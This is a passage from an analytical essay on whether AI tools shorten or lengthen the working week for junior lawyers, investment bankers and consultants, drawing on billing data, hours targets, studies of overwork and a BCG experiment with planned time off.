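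Effort may rise with moderate fear and fall with severe fear. Yamada and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Brockner and others that found this inverted-U pattern among employees who had kept their jobs after layoffs. An associate who thinks AI will halve the number of partnerships might work longer, while one who expects it to end their career might start looking for a different one.

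## Law firms and the billable hour

Large law firms should show these effects more clearly than most other employers. They bill by the hour and pay bonuses to associates who record enough hours. Some partners also treat a high total as evidence of an associate's quality, as about a third did in the 1990s survey of two firms.

When AI shortens a task, the firm has fewer hours to bill, and the associate records fewer hours than colleagues who found more to do. Clients could change this by paying for the work instead of the time, but 90 per cent of their spending still goes through hourly rates, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). Thomson Reuters sells research and AI software to lawyers, and its figures on firms' finances come from 184 US firms.

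### Where a saved hour can go

If an associate bills 1,900 hours a year and AI cuts the time needed for the same work by 10 per cent, that frees 190 hours.

Some of the hours AI saves may be hours that clients were not paying for. On average, firms collect only 85.6 per cent of the value of associates' time, the lowest share for any group of lawyers. Out of 1,900 hours, about 274 are unpaid. If AI saved 190 hours and all of them were unpaid, the firm would collect as much for 1,710 hours as it did for 1,900. Thomson Reuters calls this a buffer, which lets firms automate work that earned nothing and keep associates busy on more valuable tasks. In practice AI will also shorten work that clients do pay for, so the buffer will not fully protect the firm's revenue. The associate is still 190 hours short of the old total and has to find other work to replace them.

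An associate who saves time with AI could spend it on the same matter, checking more precedents or drafting another version of a clause. LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4*, a commentary on legal billing, lists this as one way firms protect their income, since the job takes as long as before and the client pays a similar fee for better work. It also argues that firms keep the same hours target and fill it with more complex work, or raise the target. It gives no figures on how often either happens.

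The firm could instead take on new matters, if clients have about 11 per cent more work to give it. It could also do the old work with nine associates instead of ten, or let the associate work about four fewer hours a week. At $600 an hour, roughly the average rate outside the 100 largest firms, the shorter hours would reduce the firm's annual billings by $114,000 before write-offs.

Higher rates could make up the difference. A firm that raised its rates by 11 per cent could earn as much from 1,710 hours as it did from 1,900, and send its associates home earlier. Rates rose by 7.3 per cent in 2025, more than twice as fast as inflation, and the most expensive associates now cost nearly $2,500 an hour, according to Law360's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes*. But Thomson Reuters found that firms were not yet citing AI to justify higher rates, and that their leaders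 were more worried about proving they were still worth their current ones.

### Billable hours in 2025 and 2026

The Thomson Reuters Institute's quarterly *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) reports that law firms' "productivity" rose by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Law firms use the term to mean billable hours per lawyer, whereas economists use it to mean output per hour, which AI should increase. The index gives no formula, but its figures are consistent with the law firms' definition. Total billable hours rose by 3.3 per cent in that quarter. If hours per lawyer rose by 0.4 per cent, the number of lawyers must have grown by 2.9 per cent, which matches the headcount growth that Thomson Reuters reported for the year. By this measure, an associate who uses AI to finish early and goes home lowers the firm's productivity.

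Hours per lawyer fell by 0.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, Thomson Reuters Institute reported in May. Wells Fargo, which lends to law firms and surveys their finances, found that they rose by 1.2 per cent in the same quarter, after falling by 1.6 per cent a year earlier (ABA Journal's *Surge in BigLaw's first-quarter revenues* (2026)). The table shows changes from a year earlier, in per cent. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others in the same row.

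| | Total billable hours | Billable hours per lawyer | Number of lawyers | Billing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, 2025 | +1.9 | about −1.0 | +2.9 | +7.3 |
| Thomson Reuters Institute, October to December 2025 | +3.3 | +0.4 | about +2.9 | +7.1 |
| Thomson Reuters Institute, January to March 2026 | +2.7 | −0.4 | about +3.1 | +7.0 |
| Wells Fargo, January to March 2026 | +4.5 | +1.2 | about +3.3 | +11.4 |

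Wells Fargo's rate figure is based on list prices, while Thomson Reuters uses the rates clients negotiate. ABA Journal also wrote that headcount at the firms in Wells Fargo's data was down slightly. That cannot be right if total hours rose by 4.5 per cent and hours per lawyer by 1.2 per cent, so headcount growth had probably slowed instead.

The two surveys disagree about hours per lawyer largely because they cover different firms. Wells Fargo surveys firms among the 200 with the highest revenue in the US, whereas 76 of the 184 firms in Thomson Reuters' annual report are smaller. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reported that hours per lawyer in the second quarter of 2026 were improving at the 200 largest firms and still falling at midsize ones. Total hours at Wells Fargo's firms rose 4.8 per cent in the first half of the year, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4%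 in First Half of 2026* (2026).

These changes in hours per lawyer are all small. For a lawyer who bills 1,900 hours a year, 0.4 per cent is less than eight hours a year and 1.2 per cent is about half an hour a week. By September 2026, 94 per cent of lawyers were using AI for legal work, according to LexisNexis research cited in LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). If the tools had saved a tenth of billable time and firms had given lawyers that time off, hours per lawyer would have fallen by a tenth.

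The steady figures do not prove that lawyers filled a large time saving with other work, because AI may have saved much less than a tenth of their time. Legal work was growing unusually fast, so associates might have billed more hours without AI. The figures also leave out unbilled time, so an associate who spent an extra hour each evening learning a new tool would have a longer week but the same billable total.

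### What brought in the extra work

Much of the demand had little to do with AI. Since 2010, total billable hours had typically grown by 0.6 per cent a year. In the third quarter of 2025 they were 3.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, as companies sought advice on tariffs, new regulation and the restructuring of the US federal government. Deal work and dispute work both grew, though one usually shrinks when the other grows. Clients also moved work to cheaper firms. In the second half of the year, hours grew by nearly 5 per cent at midsize firms and by less than 2 per cent at the 100 largest firms.

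In early 2026, litigation and general corporate work each raised law firms' total hours by 0.7% from a year earlier, and employment law raised them by 0.5%. In March, the war in Iran began to delay mergers as buyers and sellers waited to see what would happen.

Investment in AI itself creates some of the work. Law firms advise the companies that build and finance data centres, and Wells Fargo linked a meaningful part of the growth in early 2026 to this investment. Peacock (2026), in *Kirkland leads for data centre recruitment as lateral hiring at US firms*, reported that moves between firms by lawyers with data-centre expertise were on course to reach more than three times their 2020 level. This demand may fall when spending on AI does, whether or not AI makes lawyers faster.

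### Who did it

Associates took on much of the extra work in the second quarter of 2026, and salaried partners took on even more. Hours fell for equity partners, who own the firms. Salaried partners' hours were at their highest relative to equity partners' hours since late 2018.

These are totals for each rank, so they could rise because firms had more salaried partners and not because each one worked longer. The number of salaried partners grew by 6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Citi and Hildebrandt Consulting's *Citi Hildebrandt Client Advisory Reports Expected Strong End to 2025* (2025). But Thomson Reuters says lawyers below the equity partners are both more numerous and more heavily worked. It thinks firms chose this because associates and salaried partners bring in far more than they cost.

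The same structure also changes the value of promotion to equity partner. At the 100 largest firms, profit per lawyer rose by 53.7 per cent between 2019 and 2025, and if fewer equity partners share the profit, each share is worth more. Associates should work longer hours when promotion is worth more, but shorter hours when they are less likely to get it. If the value of promotion rose by a third and an associate's chance of getting it fell by a quarter, the two effects would cancel out.

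Salaried partners have been promoted once and may hope to be promoted again, so their long hours could still be a signal to the equity partners. Their hours are also profitable, which is reason enough for the firm to give them more work.

### Clio's figures on the working day

According to the legal software company Clio, lawyers spent 28 per cent of the working day on billable work in 2016 and 39 per cent in 2025. Clio projects 42 per cent for 2026. This share can rise without the working day getting longer.

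In an eight-hour day, 39 per cent is a little over three hours of billable work. The share could reach 42 per cent if the lawyer does 14 more minutes of billable work in the same eight hours, or if software takes over some of the invoicing and scheduling and the lawyer does the same billable work but leaves 34 minutes earlier. The day and the billable work could also both grow. Clio's percentages are consistent with all three possibilities, so they show only that lawyers spend a smaller share of the day on work they cannot charge for.

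Large-firm associates have much less unbilled time to convert, since the NALP averages for 2014 imply that they billed about 87 per cent of the hours they worked. Clio also sells AI to law firms, and a rising billable share helps its sales pitch. The share began rising years before generative AI, so AI cannot explain all of the increase.

### Hiring since AI

Law firms have so far hired more lawyers. Between January 2023 and late 2025, headcount grew by more than 8 per cent at the average firm outside the 100 largest and by about 5 per cent at the average firm among the 100 largest. The Thomson Reuters Institute wrote in May 2026 that AI had so far been "additive rather than substitutive", because firms were spending more on both technology and lawyers.

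However, law firms may need fewer beginners. In a survey by Citi and Hildebrandt, 86 per cent of large firms planned to have more associates by 2027, but only 35 per cent planned to recruit larger classes of first-years (Mealey's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI*, 2025). About a quarter expected generative AI to change their mix of junior and senior lawyers by 2027, up from 9 per cent a year earlier (Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms' 11% Revenue Jump Shows Resilience Amid Challenges*). These are plans and expectations, which a strong market may have encouraged.

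Firms already recruit more associates from one another than from law schools. In 2025 they hired 6,335 associates and lost 4,442, according to NALP Foundation figures in the recruiter Harrison Barnes' *2026 Legal Hiring Market* (2026). Of those who left, a record 83 per cent had been at the firm for five years or less. A firm recruiting another firm's fourth-year associate has not seen that person work, and a history of high billable hours is one of the few things it can ask about. More movement between firms could therefore make hours more useful for judging candidates.

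### Targets, bonuses and credit for learning AI

If firms were passing the time AI saves on to associates, they might lower their hours targets. In August 2025 King & Spalding told its associates to record at least 2,400 "productive" hours a year, generally including 2,000 billable ones, according to Above the Law's *Biglaw Firm Adds Onerous Billable Target That Has Everyone Freaking Out* (2025). The rest could go to recruiting, training or winning clients. The bonus threshold stayed at 1,950 billable hours, and a source told Bloomberg Law that the 2,400-hour standard was not new either.

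Other firms pay more to associates who bill well beyond the usual hours. Dechert offered premiums of up to 40 per cent on its bonuses for those billing 2,200 to 2,400 hours, while Ropes & Gray required 1,900 creditable hours and promised much larger bonuses to associates with significantly more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Milbank Stays Quiet as Big Law Bonus Season Revs Up*. A recruiter told Bloomberg Law that such conditions were becoming more common. Cravath, whose scale many firms copy, stated no minimum hours.

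These premiums are only weak evidence of signalling, because the firm bills more for the extra hours than it pays in premiums. An associate who bills 2,200 hours instead of 1,900 adds $180,000 to the firm's bills at $600 an hour. A 40 per cent premium on a bonus of $115,000, the top of the previous year's range at large firms, costs the firm $46,000.

Vault's *Declining Billable Hour Requirements* (2025) found that several large firms were reducing or loosening their targets or giving more credit for unbilled work, partly because of burnout and partly because technology had made work faster. Targets of 1,900 to 2,000 hours are also not much higher than the average of 1,918 at the largest firms in NALP's figures from a decade ago. Targets have changed little overall, and the firms that raised or restated theirs did not give AI as the reason.

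Ropes & Gray lets first-year associates spend about 400 hours of their 1,900-hour target learning to use AI, according to Solicitor News. The hours count toward the target, but clients do not pay for them. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reported in October that the firm had since opened the scheme to its European trainees and junior lawyers. The firm also ran a competition in which 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built AI tools for real legal tasks. Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said that giving billable credit "put it on the same page" as associates' other work (Ropes & Gray (2026)).

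Reza's remark implies that associates pay less attention to work that doesn't count. Without the credit, a first-year who wanted to learn the tools would have to bill 1,900 hours and practise in the evenings, and a cautious one would not practise at all. The credit lets 400 hours of practice replace client work, which can protect associates from a longer week but doesn't shorten the existing one, because the target stays at 1,900. The firm also measures AI skills in hours, like everything else, so an associate can show enthusiasm for AI by spending hours on it. It is less clear whether partners will later value those 400 hours as highly as 400 hours for a client, and associates who doubt it may do the practice on top of a full load of client work.

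### Clients who want the savings

Some clients have noticed that faster work has not reduced their bills. Citigroup now asks law firms bidding for its work how much they are saving through AI. "Our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction", its global head of legal, Adam Meshel, told the Financial Times, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026). Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and non-hourly fee arrangements. HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* reports that Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings.

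So far the pressure has had a limited effect on prices. Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Law that when AI saves time on an hourly matter, the client pays for fewer hours. But Bloomberg Law could not establish whether clients' total bills were falling, since large firms had raised their rates by more than 10 per cent in a year. In a survey by the software company BigHand, 47 per cent of firms said that clients were asking more often for alternatives to hourly fees, though a BigHand executive said it remained to be seen whether firms were using these alternatives more (ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed*). Clients also help keep hourly billing in place. Law firms told Thomson Reuters that when they propose a fixed price, clients divide it by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rate.

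Clients can also do the work themselves. In January 2026 the telecommunications company AT&T launched LegalEdge, an in-house legal unit built around AI. On some matters it already does 20 to 25 per cent of the work, which AT&T used to send almost entirely to outside firms and suppliers, according to eDiscovery Today's *LegalEdge Gives This Corporate Legal* (2026). AT&T also plans to cut its list of national law firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20. The firms it drops cannot replace the lost hours with other work for AT&T, so their associates have to find new matters or bill less.

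### What fixed fees would do to the signal

Suppose a firm charges $600 an hour and takes 100 hours to review the contracts in a takeover, earning $60,000. If AI cuts the job to 50 hours, the firm earns only $30,000 under hourly billing, so the partner in charge has little reason to reward the associate for working faster. With a fixed fee of $60,000, the firm keeps the whole amount and has 50 hours for other work. Extra hours on the review then add to the firm's costs but not its income, so the partner should prefer the faster associate.

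Under a fixed fee, therefore, long hours no longer bring in revenue, so firms have one less reason to reward them. But partners still want to know who will keep working hard after promotion. In the two-type model, an hour of work is worth 40 to a junior. If 4 of that came from bonuses for hours and the firm abolished them, the shortest week that works as a signal would fall from 60 hours to 56. Without a contest, committed juniors would then choose 45 hours, so they would be working 11 hours more than they want, up from ten.

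If partners judged associates by how many matters they finish instead of how many hours they bill, fast workers would be treated more fairly, but the week would not necessarily get shorter. AI speeds up their colleagues too, and partners would come to expect more matters from everyone. Competitive bidding would add to the pressure, because once other firms can also review a takeover's contracts in 50 hours, the fee may fall from $60,000 towards $30,000. At $30,000, the firm would need twice as many takeovers to earn what it did before.

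Fixed fees would shorten the working week most if firms also stopped recording time, because partners would notice fewer long weeks and associates would gain less from working them. But a firm that quotes a fixed price needs to know what the work costs, so it has a reason to keep time sheets. Associates might even start underreporting their hours to look fast, which hourly billing discourages.

AT&T's unit suggests how hourly targets might survive without hourly billing. Its lawyers record billable hours although nobody pays by the hour, and AT&T's job advertisement *Lead Attorney LegalEdge* requires them to meet an annual target of "production hours" as well as quality standards. AT&T may want the hours only to plan its work and compare its costs with those of outside firms. A better test would be a law firm that moved most of its work to fixed fees. If its partners kept promoting the associates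 with the highest hours, revenue could no longer explain those promotions, and there would be a much stronger case that partners treat hours as a sign of commitment.

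## Investment banks and consulting firms

Investment banks usually earn a fee when a deal closes, and consulting firms mostly charge an agreed price per project. An extra hour from a junior does not add to the client's bill, so these firms have one less reason than law firms to reward long hours, but their juniors still work very long weeks.

### Nine years inside two investment banks

Alexandra Michel, an academic and former Wall Street banker, followed four intakes of new associates at two investment banks. She observed them for about 7,000 hours in the first two years, then interviewed each of them two to four times a year and read their performance reviews. Her first results covered nine years, and *Dualism at Work* (Michel, 2015) extended the study to thirteen.

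The associates were 28 on average when they started, and they worked up to 120 hours a week, even when nothing was urgent. Neither bank set working hours or tracked holidays, and recruiters told students that bankers chose their own schedules. Associates filled in time sheets, which the banks did not use to check hours, and many made a game of trying to beat their own record. They sat on open floors where a senior banker might be watching at any moment. Free meals, cars home and round-the-clock secretaries removed most of the practical reasons to leave.

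Some of this fits signalling, since bankers could see how late their colleagues stayed, and those who worked less got a reputation as second-class citizens. But one vice president told Michel that juniors who had been told to go home kept working in secret, adding a needless extra touch to a presentation. This fits signalling less well, because a junior who wanted credit for long hours would have let the vice president see them. It is closer to Holmström's career concerns model, in which hidden effort makes the result look like talent.

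Michel's explanation differs from both. She argues that the banks' routines trained people to overwork in a way that felt like their own choice, and most of the associates did say they worked hard because they wanted to. If signalling explained the long hours, people should work less once they leave the contest. Lawyers who left the partnership track did cut their hours, but Michel found that bankers kept working long hours after they left. They also set up the banks' practices in the organisations they joined, intending to give staff more freedom, and produced the same overwork there. In 2020 she told eFinancialCareers that the average banking career lasted about seven years and that many of the former bankers she had followed were still working as hard as ever.

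Many of them had moved into senior jobs with their own rewards to compete for, so new competition may have replaced the old. But if habit is even part of the explanation, juniors could fill the time AI saves with more work even after their superiors stop paying attention to hours.

The study also found that the experienced bankers who pushed hardest were not the ones doing the best work. In the first three years, most of the bankers were rated highly for technical skill and judgement. From the fourth year, they began to have serious health problems, and their judgement and creativity declined. By the sixth year, about 40 per cent had started to heed these problems instead of fighting them. Some of them made their hours more predictable and delegated more, and their performance recovered, while the others kept declining. Michel had no comparison group, and the banks did not let her publish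 how many bankers she followed or how many left, so it is hard to know how much those who stayed differed from those who quit.

After 17 years, Michel also reported that the banks had gradually stopped paying for effort itself and begun paying bankers for winning competitions, first against colleagues and later against outsiders. Because these competitions are over rank, a general rise in productivity gives nobody an advantage.

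### Limits on bankers' hours since 2024

In May 2024 Leo Lukenas III, an associate at Bank of America, died of a blood clot after reportedly working several weeks of more than 100 hours. The coroner's report did not establish a link between his work and his death (Fortune, 2026), but the case drew attention to junior bankers' hours across the industry.

JPMorgan had tracked junior bankers' hours for years. In August 2024 it began to treat 80 a week as a limit, according to Axios' *How JPMorgan, Bank of America want to limit long hours* (2024). Bank of America already had an 80-hour limit. In September it started making juniors log their hours daily instead of weekly, along with their deals and the senior bankers in charge. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had no limit at that point, though Goldman kept juniors free from 9 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Sunday, according to Entrepreneur's *Big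 Wall Street Banks Are Limiting Workweek Hours*.

JPMorgan's 80-hour limit still allows long working weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that bankers described a typical week under the rule as six days from about 8.30 a.m. to 10 p.m. The rule also exempts live deals, when juniors tend to work longest, and industry executives told Axios that some senior managers might get exceptions.

Juniors responded to earlier limits by misreporting their hours. Two trainees at Bank of America told Bloomberg that they understated their hours to stay under 100, because going over could bring a call from human resources and make trouble for their managers. Fortune (2024) reported that one junior at JPMorgan and another at UBS overstated their hours so that their bosses would not take away their remaining free time. After press reports that supervisors at Bank of America had pressed juniors to underreport their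 hours, the bank told juniors to report managers who overworked them, according to Entrepreneur.

These four private accounts may not be typical, but they show that a banker's recorded hours can serve two purposes. Staffers, the deputy managers who assign work, look for someone with time to spare, so a junior with a full log gets less work. The two who inflated their hours were trying to avoid work, not to look committed. Signalling does not easily explain why the trainees hid their longest weeks, since long weeks are supposed to impress. But the senior banker on a deal already knows who was there at 3 a.m., whatever the log shows, and a junior who keeps that banker out of trouble with human resources may earn more goodwill than from the hours alone.

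The two-type model helps explain why a limit on hours might push work off the record. Suppose the prize is 1,250, so the shortest week that works as a signal is 90 hours. If the bank enforces a limit of 80, less committed juniors will also work 80 hours, because they give up 800 to win a prize worth 1,250. Seniors then cannot tell the two types apart. Committed juniors need another way to stand out, and the obvious one is to work more hours than they log.

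The limits seem to have had little effect on the average week, which was still 81 hours at the largest banks in 2025. However, they were aimed at the worst weeks, which could have become shorter without changing the average much. First-year bankers reported 77-hour weeks in a 2023 survey by the finance site Wall Street Oasis, but the two figures come from different surveys of different groups, so they do not show a trend.

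JPMorgan's monitoring of keystrokes, calls and meetings, which began in 2026, continues the same effort. A software log makes it harder to report a 95-hour week as 80 hours. But if the bank shows the log to the people who decide on promotions, they will also see exactly who worked longest.

### What bankers said about AI in 2026

Most accounts of AI and workload in banking are anecdotal, and many come from one recruitment site, eFinancialCareers, whose readers have more reason to write in when they are unhappy.

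Butcher's *Bank CEO admits that AI will not necessarily make anyone's job easier* quotes an analyst who said in April 2026 that "my workload has doubled". It also reports that juniors more generally complained that work had become an endless cycle of prompts and small changes, while senior bankers said they did not need to hire because the AI was doing the work. The analyst gave no figure for hours. If AI had also doubled what the analyst could do in an hour, the week would be as long as before, as in the output-only version of the model. If the tools had saved less time than the senior bankers assumed, the week would be longer.

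Butcher also quoted Kentaro Okuda, chief executive of the Japanese investment bank Nomura, who was speaking at the bank's investment forum in December 2026. Okuda said that someone who used to make ten decisions a day would have to make many more, because AI would bring more matters up for decision. When staff ask him whether AI will make their jobs easier, he tells them it may not, because it "will probably enable us to do more things". This is one executive's forecast, and he offered no data. By his reasoning, when software speeds up the preparation of proposals, the people who approve them become the bottleneck and work longer days, even if no one is competing for promotion.

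In *I am a senior quant in an investment bank*, Reitz, a pseudonymous quant (a specialist who builds mathematical models for a bank), describes the same problem from a subordinate's point of view. Reitz says heads of business had started sending long specifications, some of 200 pages, that they had plainly written with AI and that often made no sense. Reitz puts the documents into an AI tool and tries to carry them out, because contradicting senior people is risky. The boss saves time by making more work for the subordinate. Reitz has more than ten years' experience, so this account isn't evidence about juniors in particular, though they are even less able to refuse.

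AI may also save analysts less time than their managers think. Toulon describes a test from November 2026 in *Frontier AI models are struggling*. The training company Handshake AI gave AI agents the job of an analyst at a fictional bank. Each agent had to find its instructions among more than 1,300 emails on average, build a financial model, handle corrections along the way and send the result to the right person on time. The three best, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did more than twice as well on the first attempt as any others, but Toulon still judged the models broadly unsuccessful. He warns that the ranking will soon be out of date because new models appear so often. For now, someone, usually an analyst, has to find and fix the mistakes.

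### Smaller analyst intakes

*Replacing Low-Value Human Capital* (Zhao, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises a Bloomberg report of 7 June 2026 that large US banks were recruiting fewer first-year analysts while spending heavily on AI. The summary gives no figures for any bank. It adds that some observers suspected banks of blaming AI for ordinary cost-cutting, and that banks could not stop junior hiring altogether because they train their future managers on the job.

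The report of cuts seems to conflict with Davies's claim in November that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry, but both could be true if smaller banks or other departments hired more. Chief executives also disagree. One wants fewer analysts, while Adams quotes another who would hire more if AI made them more productive.

Smaller intakes can lengthen the working week for those who remain, even without signalling. In the first section's example, a bank has 100 analysts who each work 80 hours a week, or 8,000 hours in all. It expects AI to save a quarter of that time, so it keeps 75 analysts. If AI saves only an eighth, 7,000 hours of work remain, and each analyst has to work about 93 hours a week.

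Something like this happened on one trading desk, though the stated reason was cost-cutting, not AI. A junior at a large European bank wrote that it had dismissed two colleagues who had joined one and two years earlier, and that two first-year analysts would have to pick up their work (Griffith, in *Hypocritical managing directors are cutting juniors in banks. Beware!*). Griffith believed managers wanted to frighten those who stayed. The bank had given neither dismissed colleague a formal chance to improve first. If staff conclude that dismissals have little to do with performance, they have no particular reason to stay late out of fear, but the extra work will keep them there anyway.

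### Consultants who only seemed to work 80 hours

The clearest evidence on appearances comes from Reid (2015), *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image*, a study of the American offices of an elite strategy consulting firm that expected people to work 80-hour weeks, travel at short notice and put clients ahead of their families. Reid interviewed 82 consultants, 64 men and 18 women, and had access to the firm's performance reviews and personnel records.

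She sorted the consultants into three groups. Some embraced the firm's ideal and worked the hours. Others "passed", working less but letting the firm believe they were fully devoted. The rest revealed that they wanted something different, often by asking for reduced hours or leave. According to ABA Journal's *Can workers get glowing reviews by 'passing' as workaholics?*, 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women passed. Quartz's *How people succeed in high pressure jobs without working 80-hour weeks* puts the share who revealed at 27 per cent of the men and 44.5 per cent of the women. The headcounts in the table are calculated from these percentages, with those who embraced the ideal as the remainder.

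| | Men | Women | Average rating out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embraced the ideal | 27 | 8 | About 3 |
| Passed | 20 | 2 | About 3 |
| Revealed | 17 | 8 | Below 3 |

The men who passed as ideal workers worked 50 to 60 hours a week, according to Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers*. They looked for local clients to avoid travelling, worked from home, and arranged with close colleagues to cover for one another. One had the highest possible rating despite skiing on five days of the previous week, taking calls in the morning and evening. Those who passed won promotion at least as quickly as those who embraced the ideal. The consultants who revealed that they did not fit it were less likely to win promotion, and eight of the 25 left within a year. One man asked for three months of paternity leave and took half after the firm reacted badly. He worked 80-hour weeks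 for the rest of the year, but his rating fell and he missed an expected promotion.

The ratings suggest that managers rewarded the appearance of long hours and constant availability, and got little from the hours themselves. Consultants who worked the extra 20 or 30 hours were rated no better than those who only appeared to, while those who revealed that they wanted to work less were rated lower. In its reviews, the firm openly valued commitment and availability. One consultant got a poor evaluation for arriving at 8.30 a.m., half an hour late, during a period when the team was meeting every night from 2 to 4 a.m.

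This evidence is limited because only 22 people passed, all at one firm, and a four-point scale can hide real differences in the quality of work. Consultants who managed to pass may have been unusually efficient or good at choosing clients, so others might not have done as well on the same hours. Some who revealed went part-time and presumably did less work, which could explain part of their lower ratings. The father on paternity leave is only one case, though a cleaner one.

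The result only partly supports the idea that hours work as a signal. The firm treated apparent hours as evidence of commitment, as the theory requires. But 22 of the 57 consultants who looked committed, almost two in five, were working much less than they seemed to be. In Spence's terms, the signal had become easy to send. The firm may have kept trusting it because the people who passed did good work, so nothing contradicted the belief. According to Quartz, when Reid reported her findings, the firm replied that the men who chose to work less were not the sort it wanted, and asked how it might teach women to pass.

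Heaphy and Trefalt (2024), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found similar ways around the ideal among 44 consultants at another prominent firm dominated by the same expectations. The consultants set limits on their work without stigma by getting colleagues to help them, mostly out of sight.

AI should make it easier for consultants to pass as people who work long hours. A consultant who finishes a set of slides by four o'clock with an AI tool can keep answering messages until ten, and the partner will notice no difference. Some of the time saved in consulting may therefore become free time that nobody reports. Surveys of consultants' hours could also miss it if respondents overstate their hours to protect their image.

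### One night off a week at Boston Consulting Group

Reid's consultants cut their hours secretly, whereas a trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested what happened when everyone on a team cut back openly. *Making Time Off Predictable* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) begins with a survey of 1,000 professionals, 94 per cent of whom worked 50 hours a week or more. Nearly half of those worked over 65. Most also spent 20 to 25 hours a week monitoring their phones outside the office.

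In the first experiment, each consultant on a team of four had to take one full day off in the middle of every week. That left each of them working 80 per cent of the time, so BCG added a fifth consultant to give the client the equivalent of four. In the second, the team got no extra people, and each member stopped all work, including email, at 6 p.m. one night a week. Perlow and Porter deliberately picked demanding projects for both experiments, one of them with a new client BCG badly wanted to keep.

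The consultants resisted at first. They worried about the client, about leaving work to teammates and about promotion. One said it was hard to believe that the firm would pass over "the person who appears to be working harder" for someone who took a day off. Managers had to push people out of the office. Even so, the second team took 98 per cent of its nights off in the week planned.

The results were good on almost every measure. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of Perlow's later book, the first night-off team's average week fell from 64.5 hours to 57.7 over a 29-week project. The drop was larger than one free evening, so the team did not simply move the work to the weekend. Ten more teams then tried a night off. After five months, consultants on the experimental teams rated their work 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than other consultants did, across six measures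 including job satisfaction, work-life balance and learning. Everyone on the experimental teams wanted their next project to run the same way, as did 76 per cent of the rest of the office.

BCG's consultants feared taking a night off, but liked it once the whole team had to. This is close to what a rat-race model would predict, and to what law associates told Landers and colleagues. The match is imperfect because consultants compete for promotion with the whole office, not only with their team. Perlow and Porter do not report whether the experiment affected participants' chances of promotion, which the consultants had feared it would hurt. The firm did begin testing review forms that measured how well juniors kept their personal commitments, which would help protect them.

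The trial also weakens the argument that clients need one person who is always available. To cover for each other, the first team gave each piece of work a second owner and wrote a nightly blog so that anyone could pick up a colleague's task. One client thought the consultants had become better informed about the whole project.

Perlow and Porter did not assign teams at random. They acted as facilitators on the first two projects, senior partners backed the trial, and people often respond well to attention. When BCG extended the trial, some teams kept the night off but dropped the weekly meeting about how to protect it, while others kept the meeting but dropped the night off. Both groups did much worse. The practice still spread, from 189 consultants in the first year to 1,400 by the third.

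Perlow had also looked at earlier attempts to make work more efficient. Knowledge at Wharton reports that firms had usually put the time they saved back into more work, and staff schedules barely changed. This absorption happened years before generative AI. The BCG teams instead fixed the time off first, then had to become efficient enough to take it.

### AI at the consulting firms

The figures that consulting firms have released since 2025 describe their tools more than their staff. McKinsey's count of its AI agents doesn't show how much work the agents take over or what employees do with the time saved. The time its leadership says AI has saved comes to less than one hour a week per employee. Even if every consultant had worked that much less, a survey of working time would barely have detected it. One planned evening off had about nine times as large an effect on the BCG team's week.

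If juniors saved three times the average, they would have gained between two and two and a half hours a week. The 2023 experiment with BCG consultants tested the quality of their answers to set tasks and did not measure their weekly hours. In consulting, the argument that AI leaves hours unchanged therefore rests mostly on how these firms treated hours before AI arrived.

Working hours also depend on how firms staff their projects. Suppose agents take over a fifth of the work of a five-person team. A partner can send four consultants and keep their hours the same, or send five and give each a day off a week, as in the first BCG experiment. A client paying a fixed price gets the same result either way, but sending four costs the firm a fifth less in salaries.

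### Law, banking and consulting compared

The three professions differ in how well superiors can see hours, how they judge the work and what the winners of promotion get.

| | Law firms | Investment banks | Consulting firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily superiors see hours | Easily, from time sheets | Easily in the office, where juniors sit on open floors. Official logs are unreliable | With difficulty, because consultants travel and work at clients' offices or at home |
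| How superiors judge the work | Each partner knows the work of only some associates. Hours also bring in revenue | Seniors check models and slides, but several people contribute to each deal | Ratings of each consultant, which also reward availability |
| Promotion prize | One large prize after seven to ten years, a share of the profits | A bonus every year, a promotion every three or four years, and good jobs elsewhere | Regular promotions, with a partnership for some |

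The size of the prize alone probably cannot explain why bankers work so much longer than lawyers. In the two-type model, a 60-hour week requires a prize of 200 and an 80-hour week requires one of 800. Managing directors and equity partners at large law firms both earn a great deal, and it seems unlikely that a career in banking is worth four times as much. Bankers also face deal deadlines that nobody in the bank controls, and Michel's evidence suggests that overwork becomes a habit. Bankers compete for prizes more often, too. A law firm associate can have a slow month in the third year without much harm, but a banker's bonus depends on the current year.

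These differences affect where the time saved by AI will go. When a junior banker finishes early, everybody can see the empty chair, and a staffer will probably fill the gap with another deal. In law, the gap shows up on the time sheet, and the associate has a target to meet. Consultants have the best chance of keeping the time because their superiors see the least of it. Software like JPMorgan's would take that chance away. At the firm Reid studied, it would have forced the 22 who passed to either work the hours they seemed to be working or join the group that the firm marked down.

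## What studies of working time have found since AI tools spread

Banks and consulting firms publish little about their juniors' hours, so most of the evidence on AI and working time comes from surveys and records of whole workforces, in which lawyers, bankers and consultants are a small minority. American time diaries show longer working days in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish records show no change in hours among people who use it, and Korean users report working slightly less.

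### Longer days in American time diaries

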